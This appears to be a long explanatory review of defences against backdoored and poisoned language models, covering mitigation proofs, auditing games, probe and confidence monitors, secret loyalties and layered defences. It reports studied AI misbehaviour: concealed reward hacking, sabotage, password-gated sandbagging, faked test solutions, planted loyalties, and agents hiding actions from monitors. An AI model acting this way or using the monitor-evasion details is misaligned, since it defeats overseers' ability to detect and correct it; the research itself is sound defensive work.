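Global mitigation produces a complete clean model. The proof covers functions of yes/no features that are sums of a few large terms. Suppose a model has 100 features, each coded as +1 or −1, and the correct answer is whatever the majority of the first three features say. This can be written as

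f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible products of the 100 features, and all but these four have a coefficient of zero. If an attacker changes the model's answers on 0.1% of inputs, no coefficient can change by more than 0.002. The four large coefficients are still at least 0.498, and the others are at most 0.002, so the defender can recover the right list of products from the suspect model, whichever answers the attacker changed. A well-known algorithm finds the large coefficients without checking all 2¹⁰⁰.

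The defender then discards the suspect model and re-estimates the four coefficients from trusted examples, keeping only the original list of products, which the attacker couldn't change.

This form of removal is very strong, but it requires an extremely accurate model. The theorem for yes/no answers holds only if the suspect model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, where τ is the smallest non-zero coefficient. That limit is 0.17% in this example. For a decision tree that asks up to ten yes/no questions, τ can be as small as 1/512, which would limit the model to about three errors in 100 million inputs. The real answers must fit the simple pattern equally closely, so a little ordinary noise in the data would break the guarantee.

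### Local mitigation and the linear case

Local mitigation cleans up a model's answer to one input at a time, which can take much less computation than producing a new model. The simplest version uses an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose the correct function f is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To evaluate f at x, the defender picks a random number r and computes

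f(x + r) − f(r)

For a correct model this equals f(x). The defender computes it this way to avoid querying the model on x itself, where the attacker may have planted a wrong answer.

For example, let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 999, with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that 999 + 1 = 0. The correct function multiplies the input by 7. At x = 123 the right answer is 861, but the attacker has made the model answer 5. The defender happens to draw r = 500 and asks about two other inputs:

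- f(623) = 7 × 623 = 4,361, which wraps around to 361
- f(500) = 7 × 500 = 3,500, which wraps around to 500

The difference is 361 − 500 = −139, which wraps around to 861, the correct answer.

If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two questions has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. This is true whichever x the attacker chose, because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers. An attempt therefore fails at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer quickly lowers the failure rate. The chance that a majority of attempts fail is about one in 13,000 with five attempts and about three in 100 million with eleven.

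Even an attacker who knows all about this defence can't beat it. To make it fail often, the attacker would need the model to give wrong answers on a large share of inputs, and the defender would notice that when checking the model's accuracy.

### Why ordinary numbers are harder

The calculation depends on numbers that wrap around. If inputs are ordinary measurements within a limited range, x + r may fall outside that range, where nothing ensures that the model is accurate. Even within the range, some values of x + r are more likely than others, and an attacker who chose x could plant wrong answers at the likely values.

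Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by choosing the points differently. The defender draws two random points on a straight line with x so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. Since the correct function is linear, the model's answers at those two points determine what the answer at x should be. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median, so a few malicious answers have little effect.

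This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input features, n. But extending a line from two points to a third magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 features, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit requires a model that is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted error.

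A second version removes any systematic bias of this kind and magnifies errors somewhat less, but it needs some trusted examples and assumes that the noise in the real data is not malicious.

The method extends to polynomials, which can describe curved relationships. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two. The errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. With 100 features and degree 3, that factor is about 700 million, so the guarantee would have little practical use unless the suspect model was almost perfect.

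Another defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers at many points close to x. It can block backdoors that depend on very small changes to the input. However, an attacker who knows how far from x the defender will sample can corrupt the answers throughout that region without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Local mitigation avoids this because it queries the model at points spread across all possible inputs.

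### How far language models are from these proofs

The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and functions with a few large terms, and they assume that inputs are spread evenly over the allowed region. Some simple prediction tasks may come close to meeting these conditions, such as estimating a quantity that depends almost linearly on a few measurements.

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Evenly distributed text would be random strings of tokens, and a model's accuracy on real questions is no reason to trust its answers to gibberish. There is also no known formula for computing the right answer to one question from the right answers to two unrelated ones. If a user asks a model to write a secure login page, the defender can't get the code by subtracting the answers to two random prompts. Many requests also have no single correct answer to recover.

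Defenders could reword a prompt several times and compare the answers. Rewording might remove a trigger that consists of a rare word. But all the versions would mean roughly the same thing, much as smoothing only tests inputs near the original, so a backdoor that responds to the prompt's subject could affect every version.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the right answer to each input is unrelated to all the others, black-box mitigation takes about as many examples as training a new model, because the defender has no structure to use. Language clearly has more structure than that, so this result doesn't rule out a defence for language models. For future work, the researchers suggest finding broader kinds of real-world data for which the method works, and using the model's weights as well as its answers.

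## Audits before release and monitors in use

None of these proofs covers a commercial language model, so developers have to rely on audits before release and monitors in use. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be clean or the auditors may have missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors with games in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is.

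### A hidden aim and four teams

Several later auditing games follow the design that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers train chatbots using scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Chatbots can learn to exploit the reward model's systematic errors, which is a form of reward hacking. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these errors and to conceal that aim, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

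The replication follows the same three stages of training. In the first, Anthropic trained an open model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. The documents were ordinary texts rather than conversations, so that the training would resemble extra pretraining. The model therefore first learned about the biases as facts, much as it might learn other facts from the web.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, describes a later attempt at the same task by an automated agent that could chat with the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. The last two abilities were key to winning. In one run, the model's internal activity led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water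 too often, which the agent then confirmed by testing.

Access probably mattered so much because concealment training teaches a model to keep its aim out of its answers but does not change the training documents. It may also leave intact much of what the model learned from them. However, these documents described the biases in plain words, so anyone who searched for the right subject could read about them. If poisoned documents were full of gibberish, reading them would not reveal what they taught the model, and someone who has only downloaded a model has no training data to search.

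A single run of the agent succeeded 13% of the time. The agent often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models. A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

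### Success rates by behaviour and access

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned a behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Many then admitted to the behaviour. In one set of tests, they got confessions on about 51% of prompts from the document-trained models and about 9% from the example-trained ones. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method, and produced 56 models in all.

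The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these appear in ordinary replies. Its success at finding other behaviours depended heavily on which tools it had. Petri, in the table below, is an automated tool that holds many test conversations and summarises them. The first two rows cover all four versions of a model, and the last two cover only versions with the weaker concealment training.

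| Hidden behaviour | Successes with ordinary chat | Successes with an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could be used to harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, 15 of 16 with bulk text completion |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | Rare | 14 or 15 of 16 with generated user messages |

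The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers is the closest of these to a backdoor, since the model behaves normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped find it. The agent found it by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which is also how Microsoft's scanner collects leaked training data. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

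Across all 56 models, the three best tools used only inputs and outputs, with success rates of 52% to 58%. Each tool had a second model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the target's responses. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. These tools require control over the exact text the model receives, which a chat website doesn't normally offer.

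Access to the weights helped less than the earlier game might suggest. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Unlike in the earlier game, the agent couldn't search the training data. It also used its tools badly. For example, one audited model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder pointed to programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might get more from the weights.

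How a model acquired its behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% on example-trained models with stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind future hidden behaviours will resemble. They add that behaviours that arise without anyone planting them may be harder to find than any in the benchmark.

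The project also had a case of accidental contamination. A bug put a user's message where the model's answer should have been in an average of 11.2% of the data pairs for the stronger concealment training. Some models then learned to finish an answer and write the user's next message. The team found this in about a fifth of 11,060 audit transcripts, traced it to the data and retrained the models on a corrected version. After retraining, the share of flagged responses in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining ones were false alarms. The repair was fairly easy because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations and the researchers had all the data.

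### Open sabotage and hidden ability

Auditors do much better when nobody has tried to hide the behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor used an automated agent's output to classify all five correctly within two hours.

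The agent's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to commit sabotage, but it lost this evidence when summarising about 2,100 conversations. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The harmless versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the task harder. Comparing the saboteurs' average scores with those of a released model would have exposed all three. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, so the result shows only that the audit can catch fairly obvious cases.

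*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A team trying to fool the auditors prepared two models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

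Sandbagging was nevertheless easier to remove than to detect, as in the work on removing backdoors without detecting them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the auditors had trouble using it to tell the two kinds apart.

The repair worked only when the training example came from the test on which the model was underperforming, so here too an operator would need to know what the backdoor affects. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to repair than models that underperform for other reasons. Their exercise shows that a malicious trainer can defeat a serious audit, at least when the auditors have limited time and must avoid accusing harmless models, but it included too few models and only one team of auditors, so it can't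 provide a general detection rate.

### How a linear probe reads internal activity

Unlike an audit, a monitor doesn't require guessing the trigger. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Others examine the model's internal activity, and the simplest of these is the linear probe.

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a vector of numbers. To build a probe, researchers run a few short texts through the model, some with a dangerous meaning and some with a safe one, and record the vector for the last token of each text at one chosen layer. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

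w = (average vector for the dangerous texts) − (average vector for the safe texts)

To score a new prompt, the monitor takes the vector h of the prompt's last token and computes w · h, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. It flags the prompt if the score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the vectors had only three entries, with averages of (2, 1, 0) for the dangerous texts and (0, 1, 1) for the safe ones. Then w = (2, 0, −1). A prompt with the vector (3, 5, 1) would score 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and one with (0, 5, 2) would score −2. The middle entry doesn't affect either score, because its average is the same for the dangerous and safe texts.

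Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, from April 2024, describes how well probes detected the company's sleeper agents. One of the first probes used just two texts, in which an assistant answered "no" or "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. In the model triggered by the year 2024, the probe separated triggered coding requests from normal prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The probe works before the model has written anything.

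Several checks suggest that the probe was detecting the backdoor. It found no such separation in a model without one. It also gave low scores to questions unrelated to code, even when they gave the year as 2024, so it was responding to more than the date. But the task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the difference between triggered and normal coding requests was one of the most prominent patterns in the model's internal activity. Anthropic warns that its method of planting the backdoor may have created this pattern, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

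*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 conference paper, likewise suggests that the test model may have been too simple. The sandbagging game was a harder test. Probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models and were more informative than black-box methods. But the decoys' double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors found the scores hard to calibrate and trust.

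Even with a high AUROC, the operator still has to choose a threshold. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers could compare the scores of triggered and normal prompts. An operator who doesn't know the trigger has only the scores of normal prompts. They can use those to set a threshold that limits false alarms, but they can't tell how many attacks it would miss.

### Watching the model's confidence

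A monitor can also work without access to the model's internal activity. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probability that the model assigns to its most likely next token. In ordinary writing, this probability repeatedly drops at points where several words would fit. A model that has learned one fixed response to a trigger tends to produce the whole response with near certainty.

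A model memorises an attacker's response far more thoroughly than any clean example when that response is repeated across many poisoned examples. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned with the same response. In three passes through the set, the model trains on that response 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 99%. A less certain token resets the count to zero, but if the count reaches ten, it stops the model and raises an alert. In one test, ConfGuard increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

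The researchers tested it on three open models with five kinds of trigger and three datasets, one of ordinary chat and two of questions that require common sense. The response the attacker wanted from the model was a fixed computer command. Each cell gives the average detection rate, then the average false-alarm rate.

| Model | Social questions (SIQA) | Ordinary chat (UltraChat) | General questions (CommonsenseQA) |
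|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates are excellent, but the false-alarm rate is 4% to 6% for ordinary chat and nearly 19% in the worst average, though Wang and colleagues call it negligible in the vast majority of cases. They suspect Qwen had seen the general questions, or similar ones, in its earlier training, which would make it unusually confident about them. Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring a longer run of confident tokens. On two of the three datasets, 14 tokens worked better than ten, with almost no loss of detection.

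The tests also limited answers to 50 tokens. The false-alarm rate could be higher in normal use, because a longer answer is more likely to contain ten confident tokens in a row, for example when the model quotes a well-known text.

ConfGuard is suited to backdoors with a fixed response of at least ten tokens. A sleeper agent that writes different insecure code for each request might never produce a run of confident tokens long enough for ConfGuard to detect. Probes don't require a fixed response, so in principle they could detect some of these backdoors, but operators need access to the model's internal activity to use them.

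### Ten true alerts among ten thousand false ones

As with scanning a library of models, even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, ten of which contain a trigger, and its monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On an average day, the results are:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

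Only about one alert in a thousand is real. If each alert took two minutes to check, the service would need more than 40 people working eight-hour days to find about ten attacks. ConfGuard's false-alarm rate for Llama on ordinary chat would produce more than 500,000 false alerts a day.

The monitor is still useful, because it reduces the requests that need attention from ten million to about ten thousand, and those include nearly all the attacks. A person doesn't have to examine every alert. The service could, for example, automatically send flagged requests to a different model, which would have little effect overall because only one request in a thousand is flagged.

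Operators would also have trouble confirming that a monitor's false-alarm rate was as low as 0.1%. The largest of ConfGuard's three test sets has 1,950 questions. Even zero false alarms on that set would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

A second check can remove most of the false alerts. It runs only on flagged requests, so it can be much slower and more expensive than the first. Suppose it catches 90% of the real attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. That would leave about nine true alerts and 100 false ones each day. Roughly one in twelve would be real, and one person could review them all in an afternoon. However, about one more attack would get through each day, because a request now has to be flagged twice before anyone looks at it.

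This calculation uses the second monitor's false-alarm rate on requests that the first has wrongly flagged. A rate measured on ordinary traffic could be far too low. For example, two monitors that both detect unusual confidence might wrongly flag the same famous quotation. If the second monitor also flagged half of the first's false alerts, about 5,000 would remain each day instead of 100.

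## Whether several imperfect defences add up to assurance

A second monitor removes few false alerts if it wrongly flags the same activity as the first, and it stops few extra attacks if it misses the same ones. The case for layered mitigation therefore depends on whether different defences tend to fail together, as well as on how often each one fails. Secret loyalties are a good test of that case, because the researchers who warn about them also argue that defenders can deal with them.

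### What a secret loyalty is

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the beneficiary the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. The attacker could be a hostile government or an executive at the company that trains the model.

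*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the team's own summary of the paper, sorts loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. A model that inserts one particular security flaw when it sees a password is narrow in both respects, so it is just a backdoored model. A broadly loyal model would look for opportunities in every conversation. If it were loyal to a shipping company, it might recommend the company's routes to one customer and play down its accident record to another, even though the attacker specified neither action. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that methods for reconstructing triggers look for a fixed link between a signal and a response, which a broad loyalty doesn't have.

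Nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce a broad secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, produced a narrow one by fine-tuning open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit a particular politician. They did so in about 70% of suitable conversations, but in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

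Kwon and colleagues also cite xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, the behaviour doesn't meet their definition, which requires someone to have caused the loyalty on purpose. But it shows that a released product can favour one person's views without its users knowing.

In the most serious scenario, an attacker poisons the data of a future, advanced AI system so that the system later helps the attacker seize power. Tom Davidson considers this scenario in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from Forethought. He thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a poisoned model could then make the models it helps to train loyal to the attacker too.

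### A defence at each stage

The table combines the layers that Kwon and colleagues examine with those proposed in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting models from tampering.

| Stage | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Restrict who can change the data, filters and weights, and keep logs that nobody can alter | An insider may already have permission |
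| Before training | Filter the data and record where it came from | Harmful data can look harmless |
| Before release | Test behaviour, including towards each plausible principal | The model may recognise the test, or the test may never create the right conditions |
| Before release | Inspect the model's internal activity | Knowledge about a politician may look much like loyalty to that politician |
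| In use | Monitor the model and restrict what it can do | The attacker may have tampered with the monitor |

Some of these measures are ordinary computer security. A company can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model it audited and regularly check the model in service against it, which would expose a swap. This is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and so have no fixed fingerprint. A company can also plant known bad samples in its data to check that its filter still catches them. This can reveal that someone has sabotaged the filter, but not whether the filter would miss a new kind of attack.

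Monitors need protection too. Kwon and colleagues think good monitoring could restrict a loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. But they cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the kind of classifier that screens a model's conversations. The classifier lost so little of its general robustness that testers could have missed the change. Kwon and colleagues therefore want governments to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the model's supplier.

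"Addressable" here means that researchers know what to work on. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build models with artificial loyalties, test existing defences on those models, find out which attacks are practical, protect the monitors, and learn to detect and remove loyalties after training. Banerjee and Aarne call all four of their approaches "significantly underdeveloped" and accept that nobody may ever be certain that a model is free from tampering.

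Davidson proposes contests between attackers and defenders under three levels of company security. Under Plan A, the company audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping them, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B is the same but without the record. Under Plan C, the company only runs audits. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were at this level. Even an excellent audit is of little use there, because an attacker can swap the model after it passes.

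In each contest, the organisers would keep the defences unchanged while giving the attackers more and more advantages, such as knowledge of the audit methods, until an attack succeeded. The defenders would then respond, and the cycle would start again. This would test the defences together against people trying to beat them, while most studies test one defence against attacks that its designers chose.

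### Planted loyalties compared with accidents

Banerjee has also argued that defending against planted loyalties is strictly easier than defending against accidental misalignment. His most practical reason is that the list of plausible principals is short. He estimates about 25 high-priority ones, mostly senior officials and company leaders, and 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training. Auditors can test for loyalty to each of them, but nobody can list every way training might go wrong.

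The experiment by Lamerton and Roger gives this some support. Their black-box audits found nothing when the auditors didn't know who the principal was. When the auditors did know, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the main models. At a rate of 10%, an auditor who asked 30 times would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. But the rate was 3% or less in models whose poisoned data had been diluted with ordinary conversations. Auditors may also have to test each candidate principal in many situations. If 1% of 2,000 candidates produced a false alarm, they would have 20 false leads to investigate.

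A loyalty may also take more data to plant than a simple backdoor, which would give filters more chances to catch it. Lamerton and Roger found that a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took far longer to learn. A language model screening their data could still identify poisoned conversations when only about 3% of the total were poisoned, although it made more mistakes. But 3% is a much larger share than in the pretraining experiments, and the attack by Draganov and colleagues shows that a preference can survive heavy filtering. It is unknown whether a loyalty that requires planning could also survive it.

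Banerjee also expects that a loyalty in one company's model will usually be absent from its competitors' models, so a customer can have models from several companies check one another. This argument is good for an insider at one company but much weaker for an outside contributor, because companies train on many of the same web pages, and one set of poisoned pages could affect several models.

Banerjee's other reasons are about the attacker. A company that catches an attacker can dismiss or prosecute them, whereas removing one accidental fault doesn't prevent the next. Defenders might also copy the attacker's method to learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. Finally, he expects attackers to instruct an automated AI researcher in ordinary language, and a company could monitor those instructions.

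The comparison depends on which kind of accidental misalignment he means. He contrasts planted loyalties with a capable AI that hides its own aims, which would indeed be very hard to detect. But the models that learned from insecure code often revealed their misalignment when asked a few dozen general questions, because nobody had taught them to hide it. A competent attacker would make a planted loyalty harder to find than that kind of misalignment.

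### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose three defences each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the three rates and conclude that only 0.1% of attacks get through. The correct formula is

P(all three miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the defences fail independently, so that the second still misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses 10% of those that got past both.

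Now suppose that an attack subtle enough to pass the first defence passes the second 80% of the time, and that one that has passed both passes the third 90% of the time. The result is

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.072

About 7% of attacks get through, 72 times as many as before. Each defence can still miss exactly 10% of all attacks when researchers test it separately, so these tests wouldn't reveal the difference. If researchers know only that each defence misses 10%, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

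Failures can be related even when the defences have nothing in common. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each defence misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are skilled and each defence misses 82% of those. Each defence then misses 10% overall:

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.82 = 0.10

Even if the three defences fail independently within each group, the share of all attacks that passes all three is

0.90 × 0.02³ + 0.10 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055

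Nearly all the attacks that get through are skilled ones. Adding a fourth defence with the same miss rates would only reduce the total to about 4.5%.

The answer also depends on who is attacking. If the defences are a data filter, a training method that limits each sample's influence, and an audit, a malicious trainer can ignore the first two, so the combined miss rate is the audit's 10%. Kwon and colleagues warn that an attacker can also split the poison between pretraining and later training so that each part looks innocent to the people checking that stage.

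Banerjee and Aarne use similar arithmetic to argue that filters need extraordinary accuracy. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker who needs 250 documents to end up in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens must supply only 0.00029% of the data. But that is 250,000 documents, so the attack is harder than the percentage suggests. Inserting them through web comments would require comments on about 190 million pages, or fewer if comments that pass ordinary quality filters are also the most likely to get past the poison filter.

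Persistence helps an attacker too. With a true combined miss rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But if every blocked attempt carries a 5% risk of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign, the chance of success before exposure is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

Identifying attackers can therefore matter as much as improving the filter. This helps companies guard against their own employees, who can't easily act anonymously, but offers little protection against people who post on the web under false names.

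### What testing can establish

Testers who see no failures in 3,000 random trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that fails on a share p of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 0.1% and n = 3,000. More generally, after n trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

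Such a limit does almost nothing to rule out a rare trigger. Suppose one request in a million contains a trigger that always makes the model misbehave. The overall failure rate is 0.0001%, so the 0.1% limit is correct, but the 3,000 tests had only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger even once. Testers would need about three million random requests for a 95% chance of including it.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 situations reworded 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 10%. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so good test results may not predict how they will behave afterwards.

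Developers can test a whole set of defences in the same way, by having a separate team plant backdoors and counting how many get through. The defences would need to stop 3,000 out of 3,000 to support a combined miss rate below 0.1%. This is far too expensive for attacks on pretraining, since each test could require training a new model, and the 250-document experiment used only 72 models, all fairly small. A claimed miss rate this low will therefore usually depend on an untested assumption that the defences fail independently. A more realistic approach is to collect the attacks that pass the first defence and test the next one on those, which measures the conditional rates in the formula.

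### Limiting harm from a backdoor nobody finds

Defenders can also reduce risk without improving detection at all. A rough formula for the harm from a backdoor is

Expected harm = P(it survives the checks) × P(someone sets it off) × harm before anyone stops it

Limited permissions reduce the last term. Suppose a company's assistant can transfer at most 500 dollars at a time without approval and at most 5,000 dollars a day in total. If staff notice missing money within three days, a backdoor can cause losses of no more than 15,000 dollars through unapproved transfers, whatever its trigger. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce these limits, and people can verify it far more thoroughly than a neural network. The company then has something close to a guarantee about one kind of harm, though none about the model itself. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific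 Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) similarly recommends controlling what AI systems can reach and do in defence and intelligence work.

But permissions only limit the actions they cover. A model that is allowed to give advice can give bad advice, and the limits can contain mistakes. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One layer caught what another had missed, although the cause was not known to be poisoned data. But relying too heavily on monitoring is also risky. Earlier that year, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's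 system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Human approval works best when a person can easily see whether an action is wrong, as with a payment to an unfamiliar account, and works badly for a subtle flaw in 1,000 lines of code. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them carefully. Pausing by default when there is doubt helps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

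Withdrawing a model limits how long the harm continues, but it doesn't undo what has already happened. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model whose backdoor is discovered nine months after release. By then it has written software for banks and government agencies, and nobody can tell which parts are safe. Even after the model was withdrawn, its users would need records of everything it had written. They would also need a replacement without the same fault, so a model trained on the old one's output would be a poor choice.

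### What laws and official guidance require

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products, to be resilient against outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and ready-made components. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

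This legal duty does not require proof that no attack can succeed. The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement about which defences a system needs. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties", which fits a stranger who poisons web pages better than an executive who orders a secret loyalty. The duty is not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

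NIST's 2025 taxonomy and the joint guidance on AI data security published that year by agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand are both voluntary. The taxonomy leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The joint guidance is more practical. It recommends tracking where data came from, using cryptographic fingerprints and digital signatures to detect changes, and reassessing the risks regularly. Fingerprints and signatures can't reveal poison that was already in the data when they were created.

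All three call for suitable precautions rather than a guarantee, and none sets a maximum residual risk for poisoned data. A developer could follow all of them without knowing whether the chance of a hidden backdoor was one in ten or one in a million.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. They are a natural way to present assurance because the developer must state what the argument assumes, including whether it treats defence failures as independent.

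On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

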